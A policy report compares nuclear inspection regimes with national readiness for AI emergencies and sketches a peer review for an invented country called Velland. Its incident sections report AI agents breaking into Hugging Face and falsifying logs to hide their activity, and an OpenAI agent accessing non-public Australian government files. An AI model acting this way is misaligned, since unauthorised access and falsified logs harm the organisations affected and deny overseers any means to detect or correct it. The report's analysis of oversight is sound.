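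Grossi told the board that, after the halt in February 2026, inspectors did not return until around the beginning of June, and then only to the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that they had inspected only Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

The most worrying gap concerns about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA measure, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material is. If inspectors return and find 400 kilograms, they will have to establish whether bombing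 buried the other 40 or someone removed it.

Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that no technical obstacle remained.

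Iran's explanation is convincing for the time when bombs were falling, and the IAEA also stopped work in February because of the war. It is less convincing as a reason for keeping inspectors out long afterwards or withholding a written account of the uranium. Grossi told the Security Council in October that a state may not suspend its legal obligations on its own, as Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reported. He also said remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites, but that nothing could replace access to them.

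On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It had postponed the step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, an opinion article. After the board last reported Iran, in 2006, the council imposed sanctions. It is unlikely to do so now, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any measure. The IAEA can document that a state has broken its agreement, but it depends on other governments to respond.

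The system still produced a useful result in Iran. In a report on 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Other governments therefore know that they lack assurance, and roughly how much material is in doubt. Nobody publishes a comparable warning when a government never invites an EPREV or puts off the follow-up.

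Even these reports can leave out information that outsiders want. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, complained that the IAEA's June report gave much less detail about the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews. The agency has to protect information that states give it in confidence, and the details might also help someone steal or bomb the material.

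### The five checks and an EPREV

Only the US exercises test how people respond to an emergency, and in those a national government assesses preparations on its own territory. A foreign government can read the results but does not help produce them.

| Check | Can a state refuse? | Who chooses what assessors see? | Do they test performance? | Is the result public? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
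| EPREV | Yes | The host and the IAEA together; the host supplies the documents | Rarely, if the two sides agree on an exercise | Yes, unless the host objects | Advice, and a follow-up if the host requests one |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Yes, by not joining; parties also skip duties without penalty | The reporting state, though others can question it | No | A summary is; national reports are unless the state objects | More questions at the next meeting |
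| US evaluated exercises | Local authorities can, but the plant's licence is then at risk | Federal agencies set the criteria; the operator and local authorities help write the scenario | Yes, every two years | Yes, without sensitive details | Another demonstration; at worst, shutdown of the reactor |
| ICAO audits | Not without breaking a commitment | ICAO sets the questions; the state supplies much of the evidence | Partly, through records and visits | Scores and unresolved serious concerns are | Other states may restrict the country's airlines |
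| FATF evaluations | Members cannot; others risk listing | Assessors follow a common method; the country has to prove its results | Yes, from real cases | Yes | Monitoring, listing and financial costs |
| IAEA safeguards | Not lawfully under a comprehensive agreement, but a state can block access | The IAEA, within the agreement | No; inspectors verify material | Overall conclusions are; most country details are not | A report to the Security Council, where a veto can block action |

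## What a review of AI emergency readiness would examine today

AI emergency readiness is a state's ability to detect when an AI system is causing or threatening serious harm, decide how to respond, and carry out the response. This includes being able to shut systems down and keep essential services running without them. A review team visiting Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing in December 2026 would find many laws and plans that could help, most of them written for cyberattacks or for emergencies in general. None of the four governments appears to have published a national plan for an AI emergency.

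GSR Part 7 organizes much of its content by what people have to do in an emergency, and a review of AI readiness could do the same. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, starts breaking into hospital computers. Someone has to notice (detection) and tell the government (notification). An official needs the power to order a response (authority), and engineers have to stop the agent or cut it off (shutdown or isolation). Meanwhile, hospitals have to treat patients without their computers (continuity), and people need to know which hospitals are open (public information).

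| Function | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A federal centre tests some models by agreement with companies | The AI Security Institute does the same | The AI Office supervises the most capable models; independent scientists can alert it | Regulators assess many public AI services before launch |
| Notification | California requires it; no general federal duty | Rules for essential services, none for AI developers as such | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Network operators must report serious incidents within hours |
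| Authority to act | A federal plan for cyber incidents | General emergency powers | Mostly with member states | Central government and the cyberspace regulator |
| Shutdown or isolation | No clear power | Possible under emergency powers, but untested | The Commission can restrict or recall a model, after a procedure | Broad powers over networks and online services |
| Continuity of services | General plans and voluntary AI guidance | General duties on emergency services and utilities | Binding rules for critical operators | General emergency plans |
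| Public information | Phone alerts | Phone alerts | Member states' warning systems | National warning system |

### Detection and notification

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, with companies' voluntary cooperation. The tests give officials an idea of what a model could do, but in an emergency they would also need to know what thousands of running copies are doing, and the company that runs them has most of that information.

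Even the developer's records may be unreliable. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts an incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A reviewer would therefore ask whether the government has any source of warning besides the developer.

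Reporting rules are further advanced, although they differ in who has to report:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers that signed the safety chapter, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
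| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations (2018) | Operators of essential services, to their regulator | 72 hours |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (2025) | Network operators, to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, generally 4 hours for others |

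Nuclear plant operators in Canada and the UAE aim to notify the authorities within 15 minutes. The longer AI deadlines make sense for a report that helps a regulator learn from an incident, but they are too long for one that has to trigger a response. In the hospital example, a developer could wait almost two days to tell the AI Office and still comply with the code.

The deadlines also start only when somebody discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long an agent can run unnoticed. The British and Chinese rules mostly rely on reports from the organisation whose network is affected, which may not know that an AI system was responsible.

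### Who could order a shutdown

The American *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016) gives the Justice Department the lead in investigating an attack and the Department of Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. That would work reasonably well if a criminal used AI to attack a hospital. It is less clear who would be in charge if a company lost control of a model on its own computers and no one outside the company had yet been hurt. The government's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) addresses part of the problem by calling for AI to be added to federal incident response playbooks.

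No federal statute clearly lets an official order a company to switch off a dangerous model. A 1934 communications law gives the president sweeping powers over communications facilities in a war or under threat of war, but lawyers disagree about how it applies to the internet, and an AI accident might not qualify. The company would probably cooperate in an obvious emergency, but it might resist if it thought the danger was exaggerated and a shutdown would cost it a great deal of money.

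British ministers have a more general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security and existing law is not enough. They could probably use it to order a data centre to close. But no government has used the power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a reviewer would check whether officials had drafted an order and knew whom to send it to.

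Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. These powers are the closest thing in the four jurisdictions to a shutdown power written for advanced AI models. However, they are part of a system of market regulation in which the Commission gathers information, evaluates the model and hears the company's arguments. The Commission has no control room that could order a shutdown around the clock, and emergency response remains mainly the job of national governments.

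China could probably act fastest. Its Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities, with the State Council's approval, to restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Regulators can also suspend a generative AI service that breaks the rules. The *National Emergency Response Plan*, revised in 2025, mentions AI security, and that year China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance on emergency response for generative AI services. The guidance is for the companies that run them, so it does not identify which official would take charge if several services failed at once.

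Legal power is of limited use if the AI system runs in another country. Britain could order a data centre in Kent to close, but if the agent runs on servers in Virginia, Britain would have to persuade the American company or government to act. It could instead block traffic to those servers, but that might cut off British hospitals that use them. And if a company has released a model for anyone to download, no authority can recall every copy.

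### Essential services, public warnings and exercises

Existing plans are most useful for keeping essential services running. A hospital that can run on paper for two days after a cyberattack can do the same after an AI failure. EU law requires critical operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health to prepare for disruptions of all kinds. British emergency services and councils have comparable duties. In the US, the Department of Homeland Security published voluntary guidelines in 2024 on AI risks to critical infrastructure.

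These plans may underestimate how many organisations would fail at the same time. If one model answers ambulance calls, schedules hospital staff and manages a pharmacy's stock, switching it off would affect all three, and the staff who used to do the work by hand may have left. A review team would ask for a list of the essential services that depend on each major AI supplier. EU financial regulators already collect similar lists from banks and insurers, but none of the four governments appears to have published one for essential services as a whole.

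Phone alerts can reach most people quickly in all four places, but the governments do not seem to have published wording for an AI emergency alert, which would be harder to write than a flood warning. An AI system could produce convincing fake instructions in an official's voice, so people would also need a way to check whether a message was real.

The best public evidence of practice for an AI emergency comes from the United States. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which officials and companies talked through a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second in September and used both to write a voluntary playbook, *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), on how companies and the government should share information. Participants could find out whom to call, but they did not have to switch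 off a real system. The United Kingdom, the EU and China do not appear to have published the results of a national exercise on an AI emergency, although all three hold cyber exercises.

### The Australian health portal

A real incident in Australia tested detection and notification. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not know about the access.

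Documents released on 23 November show what happened next. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has logged the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 |

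The news therefore took 92 days to reach the head of government's office. OpenAI's decision to wait accounts for less than a third of that time. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected "much sooner". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email.

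Australia was considering a mandatory reporting regime at the time of the hearing, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. If the law had required reporting within five days of discovery, as the EU code does for serious breaches, Services Australia would have learned of the access by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did but still 59 days after the event. A law that relied on the victim to report would not have helped, because the victim had not noticed the access.

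The foreign rules would probably not have helped either. California's law concentrates on incidents involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and companies report to European authorities under the EU code. Neither would have obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

The last nine days were Australia's responsibility. Services Australia could reasonably take a day or two to check that the email was genuine, but a government that needs nine days to tell its AI specialists is poorly prepared for a faster-moving emergency. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government would hear. A review team could test Australia's part of the process with little effort by sending an agency a practice notification and timing how long it took to reach the institute and the Prime Minister's office.

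The portal was one of several cases. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misbehaving agents. Information Age reported that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, using about 7,000 specialised processors and spending over $500,000 a day. That search should improve the record of what happened, but an emergency service would need the information while the agent was still active.

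### No equivalent of GSR Part 7

To judge these arrangements, reviewers would need a standard that is written for states, covers emergency response as well as prevention, and is detailed enough to show when a country falls short. No existing AI document meets all three requirements.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Mostly prevention, with duties to track, report and correct serious incidents |
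| G7 reporting framework, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Nobody; companies answer its questions voluntarily | Mostly how companies manage risk, including how they handle incidents |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Organisations that adopt it, often to win a certificate | Management within the organisation |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Nobody | Prevention and response within an organisation, including how to deactivate a system |
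| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Mainly human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The EU code has the most useful material on notification. Its deadlines depend on the harm, and companies that sign it agree to explain what went wrong and what they did about it. The AI Act, which underlies the code, binds developers whether or not they sign. The Act also requires member states to appoint authorities to enforce it, but it doesn't require them to prepare hospitals or police for an AI emergency, or to decide who would order a shutdown at night.

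The G7 framework developed from a code of conduct that the group agreed in 2023. Companies publish reports on how they identify risks, protect their models and respond to incidents. Readers can compare these reports, but the OECD does not inspect the companies, and governments do not report on their own readiness. The OECD also published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, which could help governments exchange information because their reports would cover the same things.

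The American framework calls for organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A standard for governments could use almost the same wording. A government would need ways to do this to systems it doesn't own, and someone with the authority to use them.

General standards for emergency management and cybersecurity could fill many of the remaining gaps, since they already cover command centres, backup communications and exercises. However, they can't supply the thresholds for action. Nuclear operators have instrument readings that trigger a general emergency, but scientists have not agreed on a comparable reading for AI that would justify disconnecting a data centre. Until they do, a reviewer could check that a country has chosen triggers but would struggle to judge whether they are the right ones.

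### The network of AI institutes

The most obvious source of technical reviewers is the international network of government AI institutes, which began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes its work more accurately.

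The members have run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in different languages, in which several institutes examine the same models and compare methods. An expert with this experience could judge whether a host government can detect a dangerous model. That expert may know nothing about running a hospital without computers or commanding a police operation, so a review team would also need people from civil protection and the emergency services.

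Another limit is that China did not join the network when it launched, although Chinese research bodies formed their own AI safety association in 2025. The network is also not an emergency service. Australia's institute was among the last to hear about the breach in its own country, so its foreign partners could not have counted on it for a prompt warning.

### The channel between the United States and China

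On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, the United States and China announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

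The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

So far, the US-China channel for AI incidents has only been announced. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), in the Greek technology press, noted that the White House had given no starting date and that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. In The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, also asked who would staff each end.

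Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but it could produce so many messages that officials stopped treating them as urgent.

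Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal system. If the June breach had happened on a Chinese government portal, and OpenAI had taken as long to report it, Washington might have had nothing to pass on over a hotline between the governments until September.

The US and China have talked about AI several times since September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described an exchange during trade consultations just before the Washington summit. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help reviewers,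 because governments that compare testing methods may come to trust each other's results.

Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said it was positive to have safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what that meant, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

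Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a written commitment, a reviewer could not check either country's arrangements against the promise.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it took place. It may have happened quietly, since the September round was part of the trade talks, which Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead. Including the dialogue in trade talks gets it attention from powerful officials but also exposes it to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access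 to some advanced chips, and China objected.

Other governments are setting up their own talks. 聯合新聞網 reported in *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* that China and Australia agreed in November to a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. The article does not mention a channel for incidents. Australia lacked such a channel in June, when it needed to hear from an American company.

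## Running a peer review of AI emergency readiness

No organisation sends teams to review a country's readiness for an AI emergency, so a government that wanted a review would have to adapt EPREV. Suppose Velland, an invented country of nine million people, tries it. Velland has five large data centres and one company that develops frontier models, the most capable AI models. Foreign cloud companies run three of the data centres. The developer runs the other two and rents more computers abroad. The ambulance service, the tax office and most of Velland's 40 hospitals use the developer's latest model.

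### The request and the company's consent

Velland can copy most of an EPREV request. It names a senior coordinator, proposes dates and a scope, and lists the organisations that have agreed to take part. But AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to receive the request. The network of government AI institutes could lend a few staff to serve as a secretariat, though they would have to find partners in civil protection agencies.

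The mission also has to go inside the company. An EPREV can leave nuclear plants to the IAEA's operational safety reviews, but no equivalent service reviews AI developers. Reviewers who stayed outside would therefore learn little about how the company detects and stops a runaway agent.

Velland's government does not own these AI systems, so it cannot invite foreign reviewers into the private buildings that house them. Private companies own many nuclear plants too, but their licences oblige them to let regulators in. The government has weaker ways to press AI companies. It could attach conditions to the planning permission and grid connections that data centres need, and ministries can refuse to buy AI services from a company that won't take part. A review wouldn't require the company to reveal its training methods or its model's weights, the numbers a rival could use to run a copy. Reviewers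 only need to see duty rosters and alarm records and watch a shutdown.

If a foreign cloud company still refuses to let the reviewers in, the first page of the mission report should name its data centre as one they did not see, so that nobody assumes they saw all five.

### The self-assessment and other evidence

The IAEA's self-assessment suits AI emergencies well, but its six-level scale does not. Velland would rate the size of each gap separately from any plan to close it, and add the date staff last demonstrated each task. The company would rate its own arrangements and sign that part of the assessment, since officials cannot see most of them.

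An EPREV relies on the host's documents, but the IAEA's safeguards analysts also collect documents themselves. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools these analysts use. Of the three tools she discusses at length, Krawec considered a database of public information the most practical, because nobody has to consent to it. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries.

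Krawec had models and computing hardware in mind, but the Velland secretariat could build a small file of the same kind about the host from planning applications, court records, outage reports and job advertisements. If the ministry claims that a data centre has engineers on site all night but the operator advertises only day shifts, the reviewers have reason to ask about the discrepancy.

She rated voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, but rated compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware low because no international body has the power to demand them. A peer review team would lack that power too, so an owner could refuse its request to see an inventory.

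Unlike an EPREV, an AI mission should examine the response to real emergencies, because AI incidents are far more common than nuclear ones. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a think-tank digest, reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and alleges that the attack was one of more than 80 incidents caused by testing without adequate safeguards. Reviewers in Velland could draw ten incidents at random from the developer's log and check how long the developer took to tell the people affected. Those times would be better evidence than a written procedure, although the log would omit any incident the company never noticed.

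### The scope and the sites

EPREV's rule that a review must cover every level of government also suits AI emergencies, but its five preparedness categories don't, because they sort hazards mainly by place. An AI agent that starts in Velland can break into a foreign hospital's computers within seconds, and a model running abroad can do the same to a hospital in Velland. The review's scope should therefore include one emergency that begins at the home developer and one that begins in another country.

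A host can also show reviewers only its best sites. Suppose that ten of Velland's 40 hospitals could not work safely without the model. If the health ministry picks three for the team to visit, the reviewers will probably see none of the ten. If the team draws three at random, it has a 59 per cent chance of including at least one:

1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38) = 59%

With six hospitals, the chance rises to 85 per cent. Governments rejected the random selection of reactors in 2011, but Velland would be accepting much less, because the draw takes place within a mission it has already volunteered for. The team would name the hospitals on the morning of each visit. If the ministry responded by preparing all 40, the review would have achieved its purpose.

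With only five data centres, choosing a random sample would not help much, so the team should visit every one that consents. The team should also choose the hour of each visit, because the difference between a well-run site and a badly run one may only be visible at night.

### Five sample requirements

Reviewers have no agreed standard for AI emergency readiness. The IAEA had a similar problem in 1999, when it sent out its first EPREV missions three years before the 2002 edition of its emergency requirements. A few willing states could likewise start with a provisional standard and correct it after each mission. They could agree that someone should be available to answer emergency calls without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

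GSR Part 7 is a good model for the form of such a text, but its wording concentrates on arrangements. The American idea of reasonable assurance goes further and requires that protective measures "can and will be taken", according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Emergency Preparedness and Response*. Five requirements for AI could read as follows:

1. Hazard assessment: The government shall ensure that a named authority identifies the AI systems, data centres and essential services that could cause an emergency or suffer in one, and updates the assessment at least every six months.
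2. Notification: The government shall ensure that developers and data-centre operators notify a contact point, open at all hours, as soon as they suspect that an AI system is acting outside their control, without waiting to establish the cause.
3. Authority to order a shutdown: The government shall designate an official, with deputies, who can at any hour order an operator to stop or isolate an AI system, and shall decide beforehand what conditions justify the order.
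4. Continuity of essential services: The government shall ensure that essential services can work at a safe minimum level for 72 hours without any one AI supplier.
5. Exercises: The government shall ensure that the organisations concerned practise these tasks together at least once a year in front of outside evaluators, and that they correct serious failures.

Each requirement needs one kind of evidence for the arrangement and another for the capability. The pass criteria are illustrative, and states would have to set real ones after trials.

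| Requirement | Evidence that the arrangement exists | Witnessed test of capability | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | A dated register of which services use which AI supplier, and where the supplier's systems run | Reviewers draw 20 services at random and compare what they find there with the register | The register is right for at least 18 of the 20 |
| Notification | A legal duty or signed agreement, a staffed contact point and a standard message | The team sets off a simulated alarm at the developer, at an hour unknown to the duty staff | The contact point has a correct message within 30 minutes |
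| Authority to order a shutdown | A legal power, a duty roster, a draft order and a list of who would receive it | The duty official decides what to do, and engineers isolate computers running a copy of the model that serves no customers | A decision within 30 minutes of the message, isolation within 30 minutes of the order, and no shutdown in a false alarm |
| Continuity of essential services | Plans for working without the model, trained staff and a second supplier | Ambulance dispatchers work through eight hours of recorded calls without the model | They assign an ambulance within 3 minutes to at least 90% of urgent calls |
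| Exercises | A yearly programme, evaluators' reports and a list of corrections | All the organisations act out one emergency in a single night | Isolation within 90 minutes of the alarm; staff repeat any failed task successfully within 120 days |

The first criterion is less strict than it looks, because a register that is correct for only 80 per cent of Velland's services would still pass about one time in five. A register that is correct for 95 per cent would fail about one time in thirteen. A larger sample would reduce both errors but take more of the mission's time.

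The notification test has to begin with an alarm on a screen. If it began with a telephone call to the contact point, it would skip the step where someone at the company must notice the problem and decide it is serious. Starting with an alarm still does not test whether the company's software would detect a real intrusion, so the reviewers also need the sample of past incidents.

The shutdown test includes a false alarm because an official could otherwise pass by shutting everything down. For example, the team might describe a sudden rise in computer use that turns out to be an authorised training run. Reviewers should use network and power meters to confirm that the model has been isolated, since agents have falsified software logs before. They should also ask the developer to list every other place where the model is running, because Velland's official cannot order a foreign data centre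 to stop and a domestic test would not reveal this.

Without agreed triggers for a shutdown, reviewers could judge only whether the duty official applied the ones that Velland had chosen.

The joint exercise allows 90 minutes, 30 for each of the three stages. Organisations that all pass separately might still lose an hour in the handovers between them. Ninety minutes may also be too long. *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026) reported that defenders in Singapore's exercise faced hundreds of AI agents capable of taking over a simulated network "within hours". In a real attack, those hours would start before anyone raised the alarm.

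### Testing without causing an emergency

A shutdown drill could harm the services it is supposed to protect. On 22 July 2026 a brief disturbance on the grid in Northern Virginia made data centres drop about 3.8 gigawatts of demand at once. The grid normally corrects such events within milliseconds, but this time it reportedly took around ten minutes to stabilise, and people noticed effects from Washington to Chicago, according to *What happens when data centres stop drawing power?* (Newcombe, 2026), an opinion piece by a data-centre industry executive. Newcombe notes that the protective equipment had worked as designed.

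Velland's grid is much smaller. If its five data centres draw 900 megawatts on a night when the whole country uses 6,000, switching them all off would remove 15 per cent of demand:

900 ÷ 6,000 = 15%

The team should never test a full power cut. Engineers can isolate a system by blocking its network connections while the machines stay on. They can practise this on one group of computers that serves no customers. The grid operator should still take part, because a real order might involve cutting the power in stages.

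The ambulance test uses recorded calls for the same reason. A dispatcher's mistake delays nobody, and an independent safety officer can stop the drill if a real emergency begins. Qatar's national cyber drill, which ran from 30 November to 5 December 2026, suggests that governments can organise similar drills on a large scale. According to Qatar Day's *NCSA Launches 13th National Cyber Drill Under 'Digital Sovereignty' Theme* (2026), the drill involved about 197 organisations, and one of its four scenarios tested whether they could keep working when an outside supplier became unavailable.

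Making a drill safe also makes it less realistic. Isolating a few idle computers does not show that the duty official would cut off thousands of paying customers, or that the company would obey without first consulting its lawyers. Real outages can provide some of the missing evidence. When Microsoft's services failed on 13 November 2026, the outage affected the Australian Federal Police and the domestic intelligence agency ASIO. ASPI noted that a senior Home Affairs official had warned months earlier that Australia's reliance on the company could make an outage unusually damaging. Because the outage was not staged, reviewers could learn how each agency responds to a real one by asking what its staff did that day.

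They should also check whether the backup depends on the thing that has failed. A fire at a South Korean data centre in 2022 disrupted the internet company Kakao. The loss of power disabled Kakao's monitoring tools, and much of the information staff needed for the recovery was at the same site, according to Rayad Kamal Ayub, a technology executive interviewed in Khaleej Times' *Asia's AI ambitions face growing risks* (2026). He also warned that a second supplier offers little protection if it shares the first one's network or recovery tools. For example, Velland's hospitals might have contracts with two AI companies that rent computers in the same building.

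### Finding reviewers

An EPREV team of eight would be too small for Velland. Ten reviewers, with a leader and a coordinator from the secretariat, could include:

- two people who test AI models
- two who have run data centres
- a grid engineer and a lawyer
- two emergency managers and someone from a hospital or ambulance service
- an experienced evaluator of exercises

The AI specialists will be the hardest to find. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A permanent inspectorate would have to compete with those salaries. A peer review only borrows people for two weeks, and their employers keep paying them. If the ten founding members of the AI institutes'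 network each lent two specialists twice a year, they could supply four to each of ten missions:

10 members × 2 specialists × 2 loans = 40 places

40 places ÷ 4 per mission = 10 missions

Companies could lend staff too, but those staff would be examining a competitor. Unlike EPREV, an AI mission would need a written rule on conflicts of interest, for example that nobody reviews a company they worked for, invested in or competed with in the past two years. This would exclude many of the best candidates. Retired engineers and university researchers could fill some places, and most of the other roles don't require knowing how models work.

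Secrecy and rivalry make it even harder to choose reviewers. Regulators from rival states have reviewed one another's nuclear oversight, but the US government would worry about a Chinese expert in a server room full of American chips. The new US limits on remote access to advanced chips already cover five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil. A host country that depends on those chips will not want to look careless with them.

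Timed tests avoid part of this problem. An EPREV team in the United Arab Emirates could not assess the police commander's secret procedures, but a reviewer can check whether Velland's official decides within 30 minutes without being shown any secret criteria. Experts from a rival state could observe the contact point and the ambulance service without entering the data centres. Velland should also let a government that doubts it nominate one reviewer. Velland could reject a particular person for security reasons, but not every name on that government's list.

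### Twelve days in Velland

EPREV's mix of documents, interviews and visits carries over, as does its habit of dividing the work between the government, the regulator, the response organisations and the operators. The main change to the timetable is two days for tests:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team compares first impressions and draws the hospitals and other services |
| 1 | Entrance meeting, then interviews with ministries |
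| 2–4 | Three groups visit the developer and data centres, the emergency authorities and the essential services |
| 5–6 | The alarm sounds at an unannounced hour, and the team times the response; the ambulance test follows |
| 7 | Interviews about what went wrong, and a second attempt at one failed task |
| 8–9 | The team writes |
| 10 | The host checks the facts and comments |
| 11 | Exit meeting |

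In an EPREV, the coordinator sits in on the day 0 meeting. Velland's coordinator would have to miss it, because attending would reveal the hour of the drill, which only the safety officer and one senior person at the company would know. Duty staff would still know which two days to expect the drill, so they would probably be more alert than usual. This could be avoided in the six-monthly retests described under the follow-up by not announcing the week.

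An AI review could also use EPREV's three kinds of finding and its rule that reviewers identify the gap and leave the solution to the host. Test results would make the findings more specific. Suppose a test shows that the contact point in Velland takes 74 minutes to reach the duty official because the roster has an old telephone number. The team could recommend that the interior ministry ensure the contact point can reach an official with shutdown authority within 30 minutes at any hour, citing the 74 minutes as its basis. The ministry would find that measurement hard to dispute, even if it objected to the wording of the recommendation.

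### Publication

An AI review should keep the IAEA's default of publishing the report unless the host objects, but with two changes. If Velland blocked the report, the secretariat would announce that a mission had taken place and that the government had withheld the results. The secretariat would also publish the test times within 30 days of the mission, without waiting for the full report.

Publishing weaknesses could help an attacker, for example by revealing that nobody answers the contact point's telephone on Sundays. The team could keep such details in a confidential annex until the ministry had fixed the problem or 90 days had passed, whichever came first. Without the time limit, a ministry might keep an embarrassing result secret for years by calling it a security risk.

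### When to come back

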